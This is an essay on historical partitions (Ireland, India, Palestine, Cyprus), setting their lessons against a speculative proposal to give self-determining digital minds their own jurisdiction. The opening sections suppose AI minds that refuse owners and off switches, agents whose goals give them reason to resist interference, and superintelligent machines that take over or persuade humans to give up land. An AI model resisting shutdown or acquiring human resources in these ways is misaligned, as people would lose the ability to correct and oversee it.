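# Historical partitions and the proposal to separate humans from digital minds

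## Partition, and the proposal to separate humans and digital minds

A few writers on the future of artificial intelligence have suggested that humans and digital minds should each govern a separate territory. A digital mind is a computer system that matters morally for its own sake, for instance because it is conscious. It could be an advanced AI or an emulation, which is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain. Nobody has shown that such a mind exists yet, so the suggestion concerns a conflict that may never happen. But governments have tried separating hostile human communities, by drawing new borders in Ireland, India, Palestine and Cyprus during the twentieth century. Scholars still argue about whether those borders prevented deaths or caused more of them.

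### The proposal

Lucius Caviola, who works on the social science of AI at the University of Cambridge, published the most direct version of the proposal in 2025. He distinguishes willing digital servants, which would be content to have an owner and an off switch, from self-determining digital minds, which would want freedom and rights and would not accept an owner. A faithful copy of a human brain would be self-determining, since humans are. Companies might also build self-determining minds deliberately, if customers find a contented servant's affection hollow. Others might arise by accident from AI agents whose long-range goals give them reason to resist interference.

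Caviola suggests that self-determining digital minds should have a jurisdiction they control entirely, while humans keep exclusive political authority in theirs. In the concrete version, humans would govern Earth and these digital minds would govern the rest of the accessible universe. The border would stay open, so digital minds could visit, work and trade on Earth, with some restrictions, but they could not vote there. Humans could still own AIs that are willing servants or have no moral standing, so Earth would still be full of machines. Caviola calls the idea speculative and spends only a few paragraphs on it.

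The main reason for separation is that digital minds could quickly outnumber human voters. Suppose a country with 100 million human voters gives the vote to one million digital citizens, who copy themselves so that their number doubles every month. They would outnumber the human voters in the seventh month, while a human born on the day of the reform could not vote for about eighteen years. These figures are invented, and a shortage of chips or electricity would slow any real case, but it is hard to dispute that digital voters would come to outnumber humans if copying is cheap and every copy gets a vote. Experts who answered a 2025 forecasting survey gave a median probability of 50% that digital minds would exist by 2050. Their median estimates also suggested that within five years of the first one, digital minds could have as much collective capacity for welfare as a billion humans. This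 capacity is a measure of how much well-being they could have, which may not correspond to how many of them there are.

Caviola adds that digital minds might gain political influence even without large numbers. Some could be more single-minded than any human in history, which would make them unusually good at founding and sustaining political movements. Owning capable servants would not help humans much, because the servants would presumably not vote.

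A digital mind might need far less space and energy than a human to live equally well. A digital majority could therefore fully share human values and still conclude that the resources it devotes to humans would do more good elsewhere. A border would take that decision out of the majority's hands, at least formally, but Caviola acknowledges that the reasoning would remain. If a small, peaceful nation spent trillions of dollars per inhabitant while people elsewhere lived in poverty, some outsiders would think themselves justified in taking part of its wealth. Digital minds might come to see Earth the same way.

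In Caviola's historical comparison, the United States could invade Canada but does not, out of respect for sovereignty and international norms, and digital minds that follow norms might likewise leave Earth alone. Caviola concedes that realists, who explain the conduct of states by power and interest, might explain this restraint differently. The example shows what a settled border between unequal neighbours can look like, but it offers little guidance on how two populations that already share cities, workplaces and perhaps households would establish one. When the partitions of the last century went wrong, they did so during that transition.

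An earlier scheme of zones relied on property rights. In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) described twelve possible futures with advanced AI. One of them, the "libertarian utopia", divides the Earth's surface into three kinds of zone. The machine zones hold robot-run factories and computing centres and contain no biological life. Superintelligent AIs, which are far more capable than any human, live there and own most of the property. In the mixed zones, humans, robots, uploaded minds and hybrids live side by side. The human-only zones ban technologically enhanced organisms and machines with general intelligence at or above human level. Life there goes on much as it does now, but with less poverty and better medicine.

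These zones began early on, when groups of humans privately agreed that nobody in their area could sell property to a non-human. The AIs, whose system of government protects only private property, accepted this. The human-only zones are therefore based on property ownership, unlike Caviola's Earth, which would depend on political authority.

Tegmark doubted that the arrangement would last. Several superintelligences would have to keep their balance of power for millennia without merging and without the smartest one taking over. They would also have to respect the property of people they do not need. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has speculated that AIs would spare humans out of respect for having created them. Tegmark answered that humans owe their existence to their genes but use birth control anyway. The machines could also acquire the land without breaking any rules. They could persuade owners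 in the mixed zones to sell in exchange for a life of luxury, and they could encourage campaigns to lift the ban on sales in the human-only zones, where a parent with a dying child would have a strong reason to sell. A border can fail because the people behind it agree to give it up, a danger that scholars of partition, who have focused on armies and militias, have had little reason to study.

Current law is far from either scheme. Legal systems that have ruled on the matter treat AI systems as objects that people own and are responsible for, and some American legislators want to keep it that way. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary Caviola co-wrote, bills to exclude AI from legal status have come up in 12 states since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted bans. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its bill by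 94 votes to 2 in March 2026 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). By contrast, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has raised the idea of "non-human corporations", which Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, counts among a growing number of calls for AI personhood.

### What counts as a partition

The political scientist Brendan O'Leary (2006), in *Debating Partition*, defines a partition as a fresh political border that cuts through at least one community's national homeland. A secession is different, because the departing territory leaves along a border that already exists. Slovenia seceded from Yugoslavia in 1991 as a republic whose limits everyone knew, with its own parliament and administration in place. In a partition somebody first has to decide which villages go where. (Whether a line between Earth and everywhere else would meet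 O'Leary's definition depends on whose homeland, if anyone's, it would cross.)

In *Drawing the Line, Writing Beyond It*, the historians Arie Dubnov and Laura Robson reserve the word "partition" for a division of territory that gives real authority to local populations, which it newly defines as national. Its stated purpose is to reduce or end a conflict between communities. Historians often use the word for earlier divisions too, such as that of the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth in the late eighteenth century, but the powers that divided the Commonwealth kept the pieces for themselves. On Dubnov and Robson's account, the idea of partition is only about a hundred years old and was first applied in Ireland, so it should not be mistaken for a natural remedy that people have always used.

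Borders rarely fall neatly between communities, so partition came to be paired with population transfer, the movement of a group across a new border by agreement, under threat or by force. Greece and Turkey carried out a compulsory exchange in 1923 with the approval of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations. A British commission's 1937 plan to partition Palestine included a transfer that would have moved hundreds of thousands of Arabs and little more than a thousand Jews. According to Moses (2020), in *Genocide Prevention through Population Transfer*, transfer became inseparable from partition in the discussions of the 1930s, and its advocates presented it as a modern way to prevent ethnic civil war. This history matters for any proposal for separate jurisdictions, because a plan that describes only the final map leaves out how everyone gets to the correct side of the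 border.

### How four cases became the standard set

Ireland, India, Palestine and Cyprus are grouped together largely because of an argument about Bosnia. The Dayton accord of November 1995 ended the war there and kept the country formally whole, but split it into two largely self-governing parts. Radha Kumar (1997), in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Troubled History of Partition*, saw this as a partition agreement of a familiar type. She compared Bosnia with the four older cases and argued that great powers had usually partitioned countries in order to "divide and quit". On her reading, the divisions had generally stirred up violence and then required more intervention from outside. She argued that the accord's sponsors would be unable to leave Bosnia after dividing it, and that they should be worried by the precedent of Cyprus.

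A year later, in *When All Else Fails*, Chaim Kaufmann (1998) examined the same four partitions and reached the opposite conclusion, that they had reduced violence. He recommended separation as the lesser evil where threats between intermixed groups have made mass killing all but certain. O'Leary, who thinks the opponents of partition have the better case, doubts that the recommendation is as restrained as it sounds. O'Leary argues that, on a close reading, Kaufmann would separate mixed populations that are merely capable of massacre, which could describe almost any population.

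The two sides could agree on most of what had happened and still disagree about what would have happened without partition. Claiming that a partition reduced violence means comparing the deaths that followed it with the deaths that would have occurred had the country stayed whole, which nobody can count. O'Leary also points out that when a partition ends in catastrophe, its defenders can always reply that the border was in the wrong place or that too few people moved, and no evidence could refute these replies.

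Writers nevertheless continued to group the four places together. Kumar's *Divide and Fall?* expanded the comparison with Bosnia into a book. When American commentators began to discuss dividing Iraq, Khan's *The Problem with Partitions* listed the same four places as earlier trials of a single method.

Ireland was partitioned first. In 1920 the British Parliament created one legislature for six north-eastern counties, where most people were Protestants who wanted to stay in the United Kingdom, and another for the remaining twenty-six, which became the Irish Free State in 1922. The border was not settled until 1925, and it left a large Catholic minority on the northern side.

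In August 1947, Britain handed power to two new states, India and Pakistan, whose border ran through the religiously mixed provinces of Punjab and Bengal. Millions of people fled across it within months, and by most estimates hundreds of thousands died.

Britain's 1937 plan to partition Palestine was never carried out, and in 1947 the United Nations recommended a different division into an Arab and a Jewish state. The war of 1948 determined the actual dividing lines, and most of the Palestinians who had lived in what became Israel ended up outside it as refugees.

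Cyprus became independent in 1960 under a constitution that shared power between Greek and Turkish Cypriots, but the two groups were fighting by the end of 1963. In 1974 Greek officers staged a coup and Turkey invaded. The island has been partitioned in practice since then, though almost no state recognises the partition.

Britain had ruled all four places. It set up boundary commissions for Ireland, Palestine and India, and its politicians often described the outcome as other people's choice. O'Leary quotes Austen Chamberlain, who told the House of Commons in 1920 that it was "not we who are dividing Ireland". Dubnov and Robson see partition as an imperial technique from the start. In their account, it let Britain appeal to national self-determination after the First World War while keeping much of its influence, and it offered a quick way to withdraw after the Second.

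The cases also shared officials and files. The chairman of the Palestine commission, Robert Peel, had been secretary of state for India. The Palestine police recruited former members of the Black and Tans, a force notorious for its brutality in Ireland. History Ireland's *The 1947 partition of India* describes the official British papers on Indian independence as full of references to Ireland, many of them as a warning. Because the divisions of Ireland, India and Palestine all came out of one empire, whose officials knew the earlier cases when they planned the later ones, they provide less evidence about the effects of partition than three independent cases would.

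Cyprus fits poorly with the other three familiar cases, Ireland, India and Palestine. Khan's picture of departing imperialists with maps and pens suits India well enough, but the British had given up governing Cyprus fourteen years before the island split, and the Turkish army created the dividing line. Dubnov and Robson compare only Ireland, India and Palestine, though they also count Germany, Korea and Vietnam as partitions. The familiar four leave out these Cold War cases, which divided people who shared a nationality and so could not have taught Kumar or Kaufmann much about Bosnia. They might be more useful for understanding two jurisdictions that compete for power.

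### What an analogy needs

Advocates of partition have long compared it to divorce and surgery. In the first comparison, two people can treat each other decently after a painful break because their interests no longer collide every day. In the second, ethnic violence is the disease. Both comparisons are vivid, and they persuade without any explanation of how partition would work. Divorce calms a quarrel partly because the partners live apart afterwards and a court can enforce the settlement on both of them. Both conditions were missing in the partitions of Ireland and India, where minorities remained on each side of the border and no court could make the new governments keep their promises.

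The same demand applies to a comparison between partitioned countries and a future of separate jurisdictions for humans and digital minds. Resemblances, such as a border between two groups that distrust each other, support a prediction only if the process that produced the historical result would also operate between humans and digital minds. Showing that it would requires evidence that this process, and no other, caused the historical result, and an argument that the conditions it depended on would be present again.

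Canada's safety from the United States, Caviola's own example, could rest on American respect for its sovereignty or on the fact that the United States would lose more than it gained by invading, and the border would look the same either way. If it rests on respect for sovereignty, digital minds with a similar respect for norms might leave Earth in peace however strong they became. But if it rests on the losses from an invasion, Earth would be safe only while digital minds would likewise lose more than they gained by attacking humans, and a population that can copy itself and improve its own technology might change that quickly.

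The differences between historical partitions and the proposed separation need as much scrutiny as the similarities. That digital minds run on chips does not matter in itself. The ability to copy them would matter a great deal to any process that depends on relative numbers, such as the fear of losing every election, but much less to one that starts when an official has to decide, house by house, which side of a new border a street belongs to.

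## Why separation might stop violence, and why it might not

Whether a border can save lives depends on why neighbours who would prefer peace might kill each other without one. Political scientists have two main explanations. Each group may fear what the other is preparing to do, or one group may expect to be weaker later and decide to fight while it still can. Chaim Kaufmann based his case for partition mostly on the first explanation.

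### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, each side's defensive steps look like threats to the other. The idea comes from the study of states, which have no government above them to protect them. Posen (1993), in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, applied it to ethnic groups after the collapse of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia. People who had relied on the old state's police and army suddenly had to protect themselves, and they had to guess whether neighboring groups were dangerous.

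Posen thought the security dilemma was especially dangerous when weapons serve equally well for attack and defence, because then nobody can arm without looking aggressive. He thought it was also worse when attacking works better than defending, because anyone who expects a war then wants to strike first. He argued that a collapsing empire tends to produce both conditions.

New groups fight mostly with lightly armed infantry, whose strength depends heavily on how willing the soldiers are to fight for one another. A group's solidarity is therefore a military asset, which its neighbours cannot count or inspect. People judge what a neighbouring group will do with its solidarity by how that group behaved the last time nobody restrained it. They know this history mainly from stories handed down, and later from politicians' speeches. Each side then tries to strengthen its own solidarity, which the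 other sees as preparation for war.

Settlement patterns can give the attacker an advantage. If a few villages of one group lie deep inside territory another group controls, they may be impossible to defend in a siege, and their kin elsewhere may conclude that only a quick offensive can save them. Small armed bands can also terrorise unarmed civilians into leaving a town, while the leaders of their group deny responsibility. Posen added that the United Nations unintentionally encourages such attacks, because the ceasefires it negotiates tend to protect whatever the winning side has taken.

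Posen's main example was Croatia, where many Serbs lived in scattered pockets. In the spring of 1990 the Croatian authorities reclassified them as a minority, asked them to take a loyalty oath and planned to replace Serb police officers with Croats. By October the Yugoslav army was impounding the heavy weapons of Croatia's territorial defence forces, and the Croats sped up their own preparations. Serbia was much stronger then, but Croatia was slightly richer and seemed better at finding allies. Serbs therefore had reason to think that rescuing their kin would get harder with time.

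Posen considered Russia and Ukraine a much safer pair. The 12 million Russians in Ukraine did not live in small, isolated pockets, the two peoples had no comparable history of massacring each other, and both countries had former Soviet nuclear weapons. He warned that giving up its nuclear weapons would leave Ukraine weaker and more nationalistic. Ukraine had given them up by 1996, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. His warning looks sound in hindsight, but the war is poor evidence that fear for stranded kin causes invasions, since he had described the Russians in Ukraine as fairly easy to protect.

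Making attack harder does not always help, at least in theory. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Their welfare is highest when defence has a large advantage. It falls as attacking gets easier, then partly recovers as attacking gets easier still. A border that reduced an overwhelming offensive advantage to a moderate one could therefore leave both sides worse off, even if it made war less likely.

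### Kaufmann's case for separation

Posen explained how ethnic wars begin. In *Possible and Impossible Solutions to Ethnic Civil Wars*, Kaufmann (1996) asked how they end and argued that the solution need not depend on the original cause.

Partition theorists argue that ethnic war makes it hard for people to choose their side. In a civil war over ideology, people can change sides or keep their opinions to themselves, but in an ethnic war the enemy can often recognise them by their language, name or religion and will treat them as enemies whatever they think. *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War* (Sambanis, 2000) describes the theorists' conclusion that everyone in the group then has to mobilise. Stories of atrocities harden the division further.

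Where the groups live intermingled, each has people it cannot protect and can see easy targets on the other side, so neither can safely disarm. A peace agreement that restores a common state usually requires both to hand over their weapons and trust a new army and police force that the other side might come to control. Kaufmann thought that power-sharing, rebuilding the state and trying to change people's identities would all fail because they left this danger in place.

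Kaufmann therefore concluded that the fighting can end for good only once the groups live in separate areas that each can defend. There would then be no stranded villages to rescue and few enemy civilians within reach to expel. He wrote that partitioning a country without separating the groups does nothing to reduce killing, and that separate enclaves could keep the peace whether or not they were sovereign. He wanted outside powers to protect people as they moved, instead of committing troops indefinitely to hold a mixed country together.

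Kaufmann and Alexander Downes, another political scientist, later added sovereignty as a condition. An autonomous region depends on promises from the central government that neither side has much reason to believe after a civil war. A sovereign state can keep its own army. Chapman and Roeder (2007) use statistical evidence to argue that partition prevents renewed violence better than the alternatives, but only if it creates fully separate states.

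Kaufmann reserved this remedy for cases where massacre is otherwise close to certain. The theory also depends on war having already hardened ethnic identities, so it fits a country after an ethnic war much better than one where people only fear a war. That makes it harder to use the theory to justify separating populations that have never fought, as Caviola's proposal would.

Even after a war, separation may not be the only way to stop violence. O'Leary points to Northern Ireland and Lebanon, where power-sharing agreements followed long conflicts. Sambanis also discusses security guarantees from outsiders, and the political scientist Daniel Byman's suggestion that more mixing could help because no single group could then dominate. Some research fits Byman's idea, since civil war appears most likely in societies polarised between ethnic groups and much less likely in very diverse ones. But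 this research does not show what mixing would do after a war, when people have better reasons to fear their neighbours.

### The commitment problem

A war can start without fear or misunderstanding. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, has analysed wars in which a bargain fails because one side will later be able, and tempted, to break it. He calls this a commitment problem, and he applied the idea to ethnic conflict in a 1998 book chapter.

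In an invented example, two sides, A and B, divide 100 a year for two years. If they fight now, the winner takes everything for both years. A would win with probability 0.7 today but only 0.2 next year, perhaps because B is building an army. Fighting costs A 20, so A expects 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 from fighting now.

B cannot make peace that attractive. It could give A all 100 this year, but next year A could expect only 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 from fighting, so B would not need to give it anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to A, and A fights.

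If fighting also costs B 20, B can expect 0.3 × 200 − 20 = 40 from war. A deal that gave A 130 over the two years and B 70 would be better for both. But there is only 100 to divide this year, so B would have to pay A at least 30 next year, when A could no longer do much if B refused. Even if B sincerely promised the money today, A would be unwise to rely on it.

Suppose a border makes B easier to defend, so that A's chance of winning today drops to 0.5. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 200 − 20 = 80 to A, and B can keep the peace by giving A 85 this year. With these numbers, any border that lowers A's chance to 0.6 or less makes peace possible. Slowing A's decline could also make peace possible. If A still had a 0.4 chance next year, it would get at least 20 then, and peace could be worth as much to it as war.

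But A, the side that is losing power, may still get nothing in the second year. If humans were in A's position, the border would prevent a war without protecting them. And if the two sides learn this year that a border will take effect next year, A has a strong reason to attack before then, because its chance of winning today is still 0.7.

Posen called the same temptation a window of opportunity. A group with a temporary military advantage may attack before its neighbour finishes forming a state, finds allies or gets hold of the old army's weapons. This also affects peace after partition, because a border that both sides can defend today may be indefensible in twenty years. In *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic Civil War*, Johnson (2010) explains the return of ethnic violence partly by the post-war balance of power.

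### What the prospect of a border does

Critics argue that Kaufmann reverses cause and effect. A new border determines who will govern each district, and its route often depends on who lives where. Once people expect a border, armed groups can strengthen their claim to a district by driving the other community out.

In a paper that the blog Americans for Bosnia (2008) quotes, Radha Kumar describes partition aims as "a motivating element in the descent to war" and says that negotiations over partition usually foreshadow the fighting. O'Leary likewise thinks that people who plan partitions create a self-fulfilling security dilemma. He notes that the threat of dividing a country is likely to provoke expulsions, as each side tries to establish its claims before the line is final.

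Posen's work makes this objection more plausible. If small bands can empty a town with little effort, and outsiders tend to protect what the winner has taken, then a planned border gives those bands something valuable to win.

Partitionists reply that the violence comes from the collapse of the old authority. By O'Leary's account, Kaufmann blames the killing in Ireland, India and Palestine mainly on the end of British policing and military control. Some violence would probably have followed a British withdrawal even without partition, but partition gave people more to fear. O'Leary argues that the security dilemma would have been less severe if Britain had handed power to a single central authority instead of two new governments.

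Partitionists also say that expulsions are often under way before anyone proposes a border. When John Mearsheimer and Robert Pape called for the partition of Bosnia in 1993, they argued that the only remaining choice was between an organised transfer and the methods of the ethnic cleansers. Kumar traces this "lesser evil" reasoning to British colonial justifications, according to *Pros and cons of partition*, an Irish Times review of her book. The reasoning is strongest when militias are already emptying villages and nobody is willing to stop them, and much weaker in a country still at peace, where announcing a border might start the expulsions.

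O'Leary doubts that partition was a last resort in Ireland, India and Palestine. The leaders who wanted it, among them Ulster Unionists and Zionists, mostly refused to try power-sharing or a federation, and Britain had said it would not force them to. Those arrangements might have failed, but it is hard to call partition a last resort when the people demanding it had blocked the alternatives.

### New minorities and new wars

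Kaufmann's remedy requires territories where few members of the other group remain, and drawing a border seldom creates them. Donald Horowitz, in *Ethnic Groups in Conflict* (1985), argued that partition was unlikely to produce homogeneous or harmonious states. O'Leary partly disagrees, because the new states have often been more religiously uniform than the territories they replaced. But he agrees that new borders usually leave large minorities behind.

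The division of Bengal in 1947 is a good example because the line was unusually fair to both groups. Muslims outnumbered Hindus by 56 to 44 in the undivided province, and by O'Leary's figures each half had a majority of about 70%. Roughly 17.5 million people still ended up in the half where they were a minority.

More thorough separation has had other causes. O'Leary cites seven European states, created after 1919, that survived the Second World War in some form. National minorities fell from 25% of their population in the 1930s to 7.2% in the 1970s, mostly through genocide, expulsion and assimilation. Anyone who wants the separation Kaufmann describes must therefore also accept a population transfer, as Kaufmann does.

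A remaining minority, the members of one group who live on the other group's side of a new border, may seek help from a kin state across the border that claims to speak for them. The security dilemma can then reappear between governments with regular armies. India and Pakistan fought wars in 1948, 1965 and 1971, and both now have nuclear weapons. A partitionist could reply that armies facing each other across a defended line endanger civilians less than militias on the same street do. Posen also thought that nuclear deterrence could make two groups less afraid of each other's solidarity. Deterrence may well make wars less frequent, but any war that did happen could be far worse.

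Even a fairly clean separation can end in another war. *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* (Fearon, 2004) gave the example of Azerbaijan, which lost Nagorno-Karabakh and surrounding territory to Armenian forces in the early 1990s. This created a de facto partition, one that existed in practice but lacked general international recognition. Fearon noted that displaced Azeris in camps were developing an ideology of revenge and return. Azerbaijan retook much of the territory in a war in 2020 and the rest of Nagorno-Karabakh in 2023, when almost all the Armenians still living there fled.

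Partitionists can answer that the Armenian territory never became a recognised sovereign state, so their later condition was not met. That is true, but recognition alone does not stop an invading army. Sambanis argues that a new state, too, depends on a credible promise, because the state it left may attack again once the balance of power changes. He thinks only strong outside guarantees could prevent this, and such guarantees might also have protected a settlement without a new border.

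Sambanis adds that leaders often start wars for gain. A border may calm frightened villagers, but it does not reduce a leader's ambition, and it may give him a treasury and an army. *The paradox of ethnic partition*, a study of Bosnia and Kosovo, finds that after de facto partition, self-governing ethnic territories weakened the central government, helped ultra-nationalists win elections and put public money in the hands of militia leaders who benefited from continued conflict. Chapman and Roeder would call such territories half-measures. Full independence would end the struggle over the central government, although it might leave the same leaders in charge.

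*Academe says “no” to partition* (2018), Sinisa Vukovic's summary of the research, lists further ways partition can lead to violence. It can activate new ethnic or ideological divisions, weaken one state's economy or set off a struggle for control of the new government. Vukovic says contemporary studies are unanimous that partition is at best a poor solution. That overstates the agreement, since Chapman and Roeder reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2007.

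### Rewarding violence

A partition could stop the violence in one country and still cause deaths elsewhere. Fearon argues that if the major powers divide a country once the killing reaches a certain level, separatist leaders in other countries have an incentive to reach that level too. He imagines assassins campaigning for the independence of Staten Island, a borough of New York. Nobody would give them a seat at the United Nations, because that would encourage imitators. Fearon thinks that requiring more deaths before granting a state creates the same incentive.

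Fearon's real-world example is Kosovo. Before the Dayton accord of 1995, Kosovo's Albanians were debating whether to resist Serbian rule peacefully or by force. They then saw the accord reward the Bosnian Serbs' violence with something close to independence. The Kosovo Liberation Army began a guerrilla campaign and deliberately provoked Serbian attacks, and in 1999 NATO intervened on the Kosovars' side. The example is suggestive, but Fearon acknowledges that the guerrillas also benefited from a flood of weapons from Albania, so Dayton was not the only thing that had changed.

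Kaufmann dismissed the problem in one sentence, arguing that governments usually make secession so painful that "only groups that see no viable alternative try". Fearon answers that ethnic groups rarely decide together whether to secede. A small faction can start an insurgency, attack members of its own group who hold back and provoke the government into retaliating against everyone. Ordinary people suffer most of the harm, while the faction's leaders have a chance of running a state.

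Fearon also points out that a small incentive could matter because so many groups might respond to it. He counted 708 ethnic minorities that each made up at least 1% of their country's population in the 1990s. At least 100 of them had members who took part in a significant rebellion between 1945 and 1998. The list can also grow, because politicians can turn cultural differences into national ones when they could win a state by doing so. In 1800 a Catholic peasant in Bavaria was probably about as different from a Prussian as a Croatian peasant was from a Serb. Germany absorbed Bavaria, but many Croats continued to resist rule from Belgrade. If politicians partly create nations in this way, giving each nation a state may never end the demand for new states.

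Sambanis regarded this question as close to settled in the partitionists' favour, because studies had found that ethnic partition movements rarely spread from country to country. Fearon himself had argued in 1998 that a war in one country does little to cause wars in others. He distinguishes this from a change in what the major powers will reward, which would affect every separatist leader's calculations at once. The distinction is reasonable, but it means we can learn little from the existing studies about a deliberate policy of partition, since the major powers have never adopted one.

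Fearon also worries about the norm against changing borders by force, which he compares to an arms control agreement. Each state can spend less on defence because the others refrain from dividing it, and weaker states would have more reason to seek nuclear weapons if the major powers began dividing them. In 2004 he wrote that the major powers had very rarely broken this norm since the 1950s, but Russia's annexations in Ukraine have since badly damaged it.

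Neither worry rules out partitions that both sides accept, such as the division of Czechoslovakia, and Fearon does not oppose them. For other cases, he suggests that outside support for partition should depend on whether a government meets agreed standards for treating minorities. Peaceful minorities would then have as good a claim as violent ones, and governments would have a reason to treat both better. He admits that rebels could still try to provoke abuses, and that states would struggle to agree on the standards.

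### Where the predictions differ

Not everyone on either side holds all of the views below, but these are the main disagreements that evidence could help to settle.

| Question | Partitionists expect | Critics expect |
|---|---|---|
| When does violence rise? | When central authority collapses, with or without a planned border | When people begin to expect a partition, especially in disputed districts |
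| Does war return? | Less often if the groups live apart | About as often, sometimes as a war between states |
| How does mixed settlement matter? | More mixing brings more violence after a war | Leaders, policing and institutions matter more |
| What happens to remaining minorities? | They are safer if they are too small to look threatening | They stay exposed, and new divisions open within the majority |
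| Does sovereignty help? | Yes, because autonomy depends on promises | Not reliably, because new states can also attack each other |
| Are the new states more democratic? | Yes, because they are less divided | Often not, because they may repress their minorities |
| What happens in other countries? | Very little | Separatists learn that violence can win a state |

The first disagreement is especially hard to settle with Ireland, India and Palestine, because Britain was giving up control of them at about the same time as the plans to divide them took shape. Cyprus doesn't clearly settle it either, although its power-sharing government broke down in 1963 and the island was still undivided when Turkey invaded in 1974. Turkish Cypriots had begun to demand partition in the 1950s, so people there also had a border to hope for or fear before the fighting started.

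## India, 1947

The new border cut through both Punjab and Bengal, but the killing in 1947 was far worse in Punjab. This difference is better evidence about the causes of the violence than the total death toll is, because Britain divided India and gave up control of it on the same day.

### The decision to divide

By 1946 two parties dominated Indian politics. The Indian National Congress, under Jawaharlal Nehru and Vallabhbhai Patel, was officially secular but mostly Hindu. Muhammad Ali Jinnah's Muslim League claimed to represent India's Muslims and wanted a separate state, Pakistan. That year a British delegation instead proposed a loose federation of three groups of provinces. According to *The 1947 Partition* (Chester, 2002), Congress accepted the plan and then rejected it, and the League responded by renouncing constitutional methods and calling a "Direct Action Day" for 16 August. Thousands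 died in Calcutta within days, and riots continued across northern India for the next year.

The last viceroy, Louis Mountbatten, arrived in March 1947 with orders to end British rule by June 1948. He decided that the parties would never agree and brought the date forward to 15 August 1947. Under a plan published on 3 June, the assemblies of Punjab and Bengal could choose to split their provinces. Members from Muslim-majority districts voted separately from the rest, and a majority in either group was enough to split the province. Cheema (2000) notes in *The Politics of the Punjab Boundary Award* that in both provinces the Muslim-majority group voted against a split and the other group voted for one. The League wanted to divide India but keep these provinces whole, while Congress had long wanted a united India but now insisted on dividing the provinces.

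### Five weeks to draw a border

Each province had a boundary commission, and Cyril Radcliffe, an English barrister who had never been to India, chaired both. The party leaders thought his ignorance would make him impartial. Chester found no evidence that he favoured any religious community, but she thinks he was biased towards British interests, as he had run Britain's wartime Ministry of Information. He reached India on 8 July and apparently learned only then that he had to finish by 15 August. He protested, but Mountbatten, Nehru and Jinnah all insisted on the date. According to History Ireland, he had five weeks to divide a territory of 175,000 square miles and 88 million people.

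Congress and the League each nominated two judges to each commission. The Punjab judges held public hearings in Lahore from 21 to 31 July, according to the Encyclopaedia of Sikhism. Radcliffe did not attend but received daily reports. The judges split along party lines, so he made the difficult decisions himself. Every commissioner was a lawyer, and Chester points out that none had an adviser who knew how to draw a border, although the methods were well established by then. Cheema mentions a proposal to give the job to the United Nations, which Nehru opposed because it would take too long.

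The commissions had to identify "the contiguous majority areas of Muslims and non-Muslims" and consider unspecified "other factors". "Contiguous" meant that the areas on each side had to join up, so a Muslim town surrounded by Hindu villages could not go to Pakistan. But nobody had defined the size of an "area". A district with a Muslim majority could contain smaller units without one, and the choice of unit could move the border by many miles.

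Radcliffe often worked with small units. In Punjab he used the tehsil, a subdistrict somewhat like a county, and in Bengal the thana, the area around one police station. The 1941 census gave him counts by religion. Congress said the counts were unreliable in Punjab, so the other factors should matter more. The League defended the census and thought the commission could almost ignore everything else. Sikhs, whose population almost any line would split, wanted the commission to consider their shrines, the land revenue they paid and their military service.

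Infrastructure seems to have been the other factor that mattered most to Radcliffe. Engineers had built Punjab's canals as a single system, and he wrote that damage to water supplies and railways should sometimes outweigh religious majorities. *Boundaries Announced*, a newspaper report from that week on Papers Past, records his advice that the two countries run the canals jointly. Within months, Indian and Pakistani soldiers were fighting over the gates of one canal system at Suleimanke. A 1960 treaty largely settled the dispute over water. In Bengal, Radcliffe gave Pakistan the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where only 3% of the people were Muslim, because of the tracts' trade with the nearby port.

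### The case of Gurdaspur

Pakistanis were especially bitter about Gurdaspur, a district in northern Punjab. In 1941 it had about 1.15 million people, and Muslims outnumbered non-Muslims by only 26,000. Radcliffe divided it by tehsil, or subdistrict.

| Tehsil | Population in 1941 | Muslim share | Country after the award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakargarh | 291,505 | 51% | Pakistan |
| Gurdaspur | 328,819 | 52% | India |
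| Batala | 380,053 | 55% | India |
| Pathankot | 153,134 | 39% | India |

Cheema, who presents the Pakistani case against the award, argues that India should have received only Pathankot. That would have followed the commission's terms more closely, but it would not have separated the communities much better. By the census figures, Radcliffe's division left about 582,000 people in the minority, counting Muslims in India and non-Muslims in Pakistan. Cheema's would have left about 530,000, and giving the whole district to Pakistan would have left 564,000. Under each option, about half the district's people would have had to move or live as a minority.

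Radcliffe said he departed from the religious majorities to protect railways and canals. Pakistani critics suspect he wanted to give India a route to Kashmir, a princely state whose ruler had not yet chosen between India and Pakistan. Chester is cautious about this claim, because no all-weather road linked India and Kashmir at the time and India flew its troops in when war began. Cheema himself says traders hardly used the route through Pathankot. In early 1946, Mountbatten's predecessor, Archibald Wavell, had already proposed keeping Gurdaspur out of Pakistan to avoid isolating the Sikh holy city of Amritsar.

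The evidence of interference is stronger for Ferozepore, further south. On 8 August Mountbatten's private secretary sent the governor of Punjab, Evan Jenkins, a sketch of the border that placed the tehsils of Ferozepore and Zira in Pakistan. The final award gave both to India. Virdee (2010), reviewing a later book by Chester, reports that Radcliffe's secretary, Christopher Beaumont, testified that Mountbatten had swayed Radcliffe on Ferozepore but not on Gurdaspur. Radcliffe destroyed his papers, so historians may never know for certain whether Mountbatten influenced him.

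### The secret border

Radcliffe submitted the award on 12 August, three days before independence. Mountbatten kept it secret until 16 August, when he showed it to the Indian and Pakistani leaders. He published it the next day. He said publicly that he had not wanted to spoil the independence celebrations, but Chester found in official papers that Mountbatten's main reason was to avoid making Britain look responsible for the disorder that would follow. Jenkins had begged Mountbatten for advance notice, telling him that "even a few hours would be better than none".

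For two days neither country knew exactly where its territory ended. People in some border areas raised both flags, and some Pakistani officials started work in places that turned out to be in India. Other officials abandoned their posts and joined the refugees. Chester thinks there might have been less violence if the authorities had allowed time to survey the land, mark the line, announce it and, if necessary, move people.

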